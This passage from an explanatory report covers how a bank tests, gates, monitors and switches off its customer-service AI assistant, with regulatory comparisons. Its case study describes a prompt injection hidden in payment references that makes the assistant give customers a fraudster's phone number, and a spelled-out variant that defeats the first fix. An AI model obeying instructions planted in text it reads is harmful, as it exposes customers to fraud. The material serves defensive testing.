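| Trigger | How the bank finds out | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier announces a new model version | Notice under the contract | Major test before the switch |
| The supplier changes something without notice | The nightly count of handovers | Rerun every stored attack that day and question the supplier |
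| The assistant gets a new tool or a higher limit | The team's change request | Major test, plus an outside campaign if the tool moves money |
| The assistant starts to read a new source of text | The team's change request | Minor test |
| Staff reword the assistant's instructions | The change log | Minor test |
| Somebody publishes a new jailbreak | A weekly search by security staff | Try it and several variants that week |
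| A customer or employee reports a failure | Complaints and branch reports | Reproduce it and look for similar failures |

### The release gate and the off switch

The bank applies its release gate to each function separately, so it can launch card blocking while payments wait. It writes down the thresholds before testing starts, which makes it harder to lower them when a launch date is close. For payments, the gate has five conditions:

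- None of 600 new attacks causes an unauthorised payment or reveals another customer's data.
- Every serious attack in the regression tests fails 60 times in a row.
- The assistant correctly completes at least 485 of 500 ordinary requests.
- No serious finding is still open.
- The head of retail banking signs the release and the validation team doesn't object.

The second condition catches most partial fixes, since an attack that still worked 5% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of failing 60 times in a row. The third rules out an assistant that refuses everything.

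After the system passes the gate, the bank still has to decide how closely people should watch the payments. Morrison Foerster's summary distinguishes a human *in* the loop, who approves an action before it happens, from a human *on* the loop, who monitors and can intervene. If 100 customers a day ask for a payment and each approval takes two minutes, approving them all would take more than three hours a day. The bank has staff approve every payment for the first month and only unusual ones after that.

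The conditions for switching a function off, which come under MANAGE 2.4, also need to be clear in advance:

| Event | What stops | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| One confirmed payment that the customer didn't request | All payments by the assistant | Duty manager |
| One confirmed leak of another customer's data | All access to accounts | Duty manager |
| More than $500 of improper refunds in a day | Refunds | Duty manager |
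| The assistant repeats harmful text from a source | Access to that source | Duty manager |
| A change that the supplier hasn't explained within a day | Payments without staff approval | Head of validation |

The duty manager can act alone to switch off a function at any hour, but the team must pass the gate again before turning it back on. While the function is off, a customer whose card has just been stolen still needs to be able to block the card at two in the morning, so the bank sends those requests to its phone line and practises the handover twice a year.

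### One failure found in use

On 4 May the bank lets the assistant read payment references, the short notes people attach to payments, so it can answer questions such as "What was this $12 for?" The team treats the references as a new source of text and runs the six-hour test. The change passes, but the test does not include any attacks hidden in payment references. Its stored attacks cover messages typed into the chat and instructions hidden in documents.

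On 18 May a fraudster starts sending customers one cent each. Each payment reference contains an instruction for the assistant to warn the customer of suspicious activity and give a "fraud line" number, which belongs to the fraudster. Customers who ask what the cent is for may get the number from their own bank's assistant. The $500 limit doesn't prevent this, because the assistant isn't making a payment.

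On 1 June a customer asks a branch clerk why the fraud line wanted her passcode. The clerk files a report (MEASURE 3.3), and the duty manager cuts off the assistant's access to references 40 minutes later (MANAGE 2.4). Logs show that 212 customers received the cent, 37 asked about it and nine saw the false number. Two called it, and one lost $1,800. The bank repays the money and warns all 212 customers (MANAGE 4.3).

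A tester reproduces the attack the next day, and it works 12 times out of 20. On 5 June the team installs a fix that deletes phone numbers from references. The tester then spells the number out in words, and the assistant passes it on in 3 of 50 attempts. For the second fix, the team withholds references written by any sender the customer has never paid. On 11 June this version passes the retest, and the bank turns the feature back on. The team adds both attacks to the regression tests, and the bank tells the supplier.

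Under MEASURE 2.13, the validation team asks why the tests missed the flaw. The staff who listed everyone who could write text that the assistant reads had left out strangers who send money. The bank adds a twenty-fifth risk to its MAP list and now treats any new source that outsiders can write to as a major change. Thirty hours of testing might still have missed the flaw, but would have given the testers time to try attacks designed for that source.

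### Four measures and how they mislead

The bank's board receives four figures each year.

| Measure | Definition | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Time to discovery | Average time from the change that introduced a flaw until staff confirm the flaw | 26 days |
| Time to fix | Average time from that confirmation to a passed retest | 12 days |
| Returning failures | Share of the fixed flaws in the regression tests that worked again at least once | 3 of 60 (5%) |
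| Mapped risks tested | Share of the risks on the MAP list that testers attacked at least once | 23 of 25 (92%) |

**Time to discovery** omits flaws that nobody has found. Suppose the nightly run found 15 flaws after an average of 4 days, and people found five more after an average of 90 days. The overall average is about 26 days. If the bank cancelled the human rounds and outside campaigns, the average would fall to 4 days because nobody would find the other five. The starting date is also debatable. The payment reference flaw was found 28 days after the change that introduced it, but 14 days after its first misuse. If the supplier makes a change without announcing it, the bank may have to guess the date.

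**Time to fix** depends on what counts as a fix. The bank could report four days for the payment references if it counted to the first attempted fix, or ten if it counted to the retest that passed. The average also leaves out flaws that are still open, so a team can improve it by fixing easy flaws and postponing hard ones. Reporting the age of the oldest open flaw makes this harder to hide.

**Returning failures** can look rare because some of the stored attacks can no longer succeed. If 25 of the 60 target a tool that the bank has retired, excluding them raises the rate from 3 of 60 (5%) to 3 of 35 (almost 9%). Staff should remove such tests from the calculation but keep a record of them in case the tool comes back.

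**Mapped risks tested** counts a risk tested with one message the same as a risk tested with 600. It also covers only the risks on the list. If the bank had tested all 24 of its risks by April, it would have reported 100% and still missed the payment references. Adding a newly discovered risk lowers the figure until somebody tests it, which could discourage staff from adding any. The bank can reduce these problems by reporting the number of attempts for each serious risk and the number of new risks staff added during the year.

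All four figures are averages or shares, which can hide rare events. The false phone number appeared in nine of roughly 28,000 chats over two weeks, or about 0.03%, too few to affect any average of the assistant's accuracy. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework says monitoring may address both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. The bank therefore gives the board a short account of the year's worst failure along with the figures.

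### With a tenth of the money

A small bank with $30,000 a year to spend should first reduce what its assistant can do. If the assistant can't make payments, the bank doesn't need the payment gate or the campaign that precedes the launch of a payment tool. Its assistant answers questions, reads the customer's own account and blocks cards, and people handle everything else.

| What the small bank keeps | Hours a year | Cost a year |
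|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks every week and after each change, using free software | 40 | $5,000 |
| Extra manual tests at major changes | 50 | $5,000 |
| Two half-day rounds with branch and fraud staff | 60 | $6,000 |
| One outside specialist for four days | 32 | $8,000 |
| Reading chats, fixing flaws and retesting | 60 | $6,000 |
| **Total** | **242** | **$30,000** |

The small bank gives up the nightly runs, the generator of new attacks and most of the outside testing. It keeps the MAP list, the off switch and a named owner for each function, which cost little. The specialist may not find a well-hidden flaw in four days, so she should start with the worst harm on the list instead of trying everything.

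Small banks could also pool their money. If ten of them rented the same assistant and each contributed $8,000, they could buy 320 hours of specialist testing, more than the large bank gets from one campaign. Each bank would still have to test its own documents and settings.

### How the design compares with the 2026 guidance for banks

US bank supervisors issued two documents in 2026 that bear on this programme, and neither requires a schedule like the one above. In April the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their guidance on model risk, the harm that faulty or misused models can do. The new guidance (OCC, 2026) discusses testing, validation, monitoring and suppliers' products, but the OCC says generative and agentic AI are outside its scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance could therefore apply to the bank's statistical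 credit model but not to its assistant. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI agents on their own.

The OCC's November framework covers those systems, which it calls "super intelligence", as NIST now does. Its sixteen components include one on testing and one on performance monitoring. Judging by Morrison Foerster's summary, several of them closely match the bank's design.

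| The bank's design | The OCC's framework |
|---|---|
| Rank risks by consequence and test again after changes | A bank may assess each use before deployment and when material changes occur |
| Nightly, quarterly and yearly tests | The appropriate frequency may depend on how material the use is |
| An off switch and practice in using it | For more consequential uses, a bank may document and test suspension and recovery |
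| Restrict the assistant's tools | A bank may treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of what an attacker can target |

The table uses the word "may" because, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, which sets no enforceable standards. The framework still gives banks a good idea of what an examiner might ask. Questions may also become more frequent. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people who say banking regulators are increasing their efforts to contain AI risks. The bank should be able to produce its test records, including the dates and versions, without reconstructing them.

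The framework also reveals a gap in the bank's design. Morrison Foerster lists concentrations, meaning heavy reliance on one thing, among the subjects that internal reports may cover. If the bank's fraud detection runs on the same supplier's model as its assistant, one bad update could both cause fraud and stop the bank from noticing it. Tests of the assistant alone would miss this risk. Rules on suppliers may also change, since OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists proposed guidance on third-party risk from 11 September.

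The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* presents the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which adapts NIST's AI RMF for financial institutions. The framework came out of a public-private initiative that the Treasury concluded in February 2026. The Treasury describes it as a practical resource that institutions of different sizes can adopt.

*Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (KPMG, 2026) explains the framework's structure. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, contributed to the framework and sells help with using it. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations, publishes the framework, which places 230 control objectives under NIST's subcategories, including 59 under MEASURE and 81 under GOVERN. A companion guide gives five sample controls and four examples of evidence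 for each objective. The bank's schedule already names the subcategory for each layer, so staff can look up the matching objectives and see what evidence to keep.

The number of objectives that apply depends on how far an institution has adopted AI, from 21 at the "Initial" stage to all 230 at the "Embedded" stage. KPMG describes even the second stage, "Minimal", as one where AI doesn't face customers or handle sensitive data. The small bank's assistant does both, so the bank would probably belong in one of the two higher stages, despite its size and its $30,000 budget.
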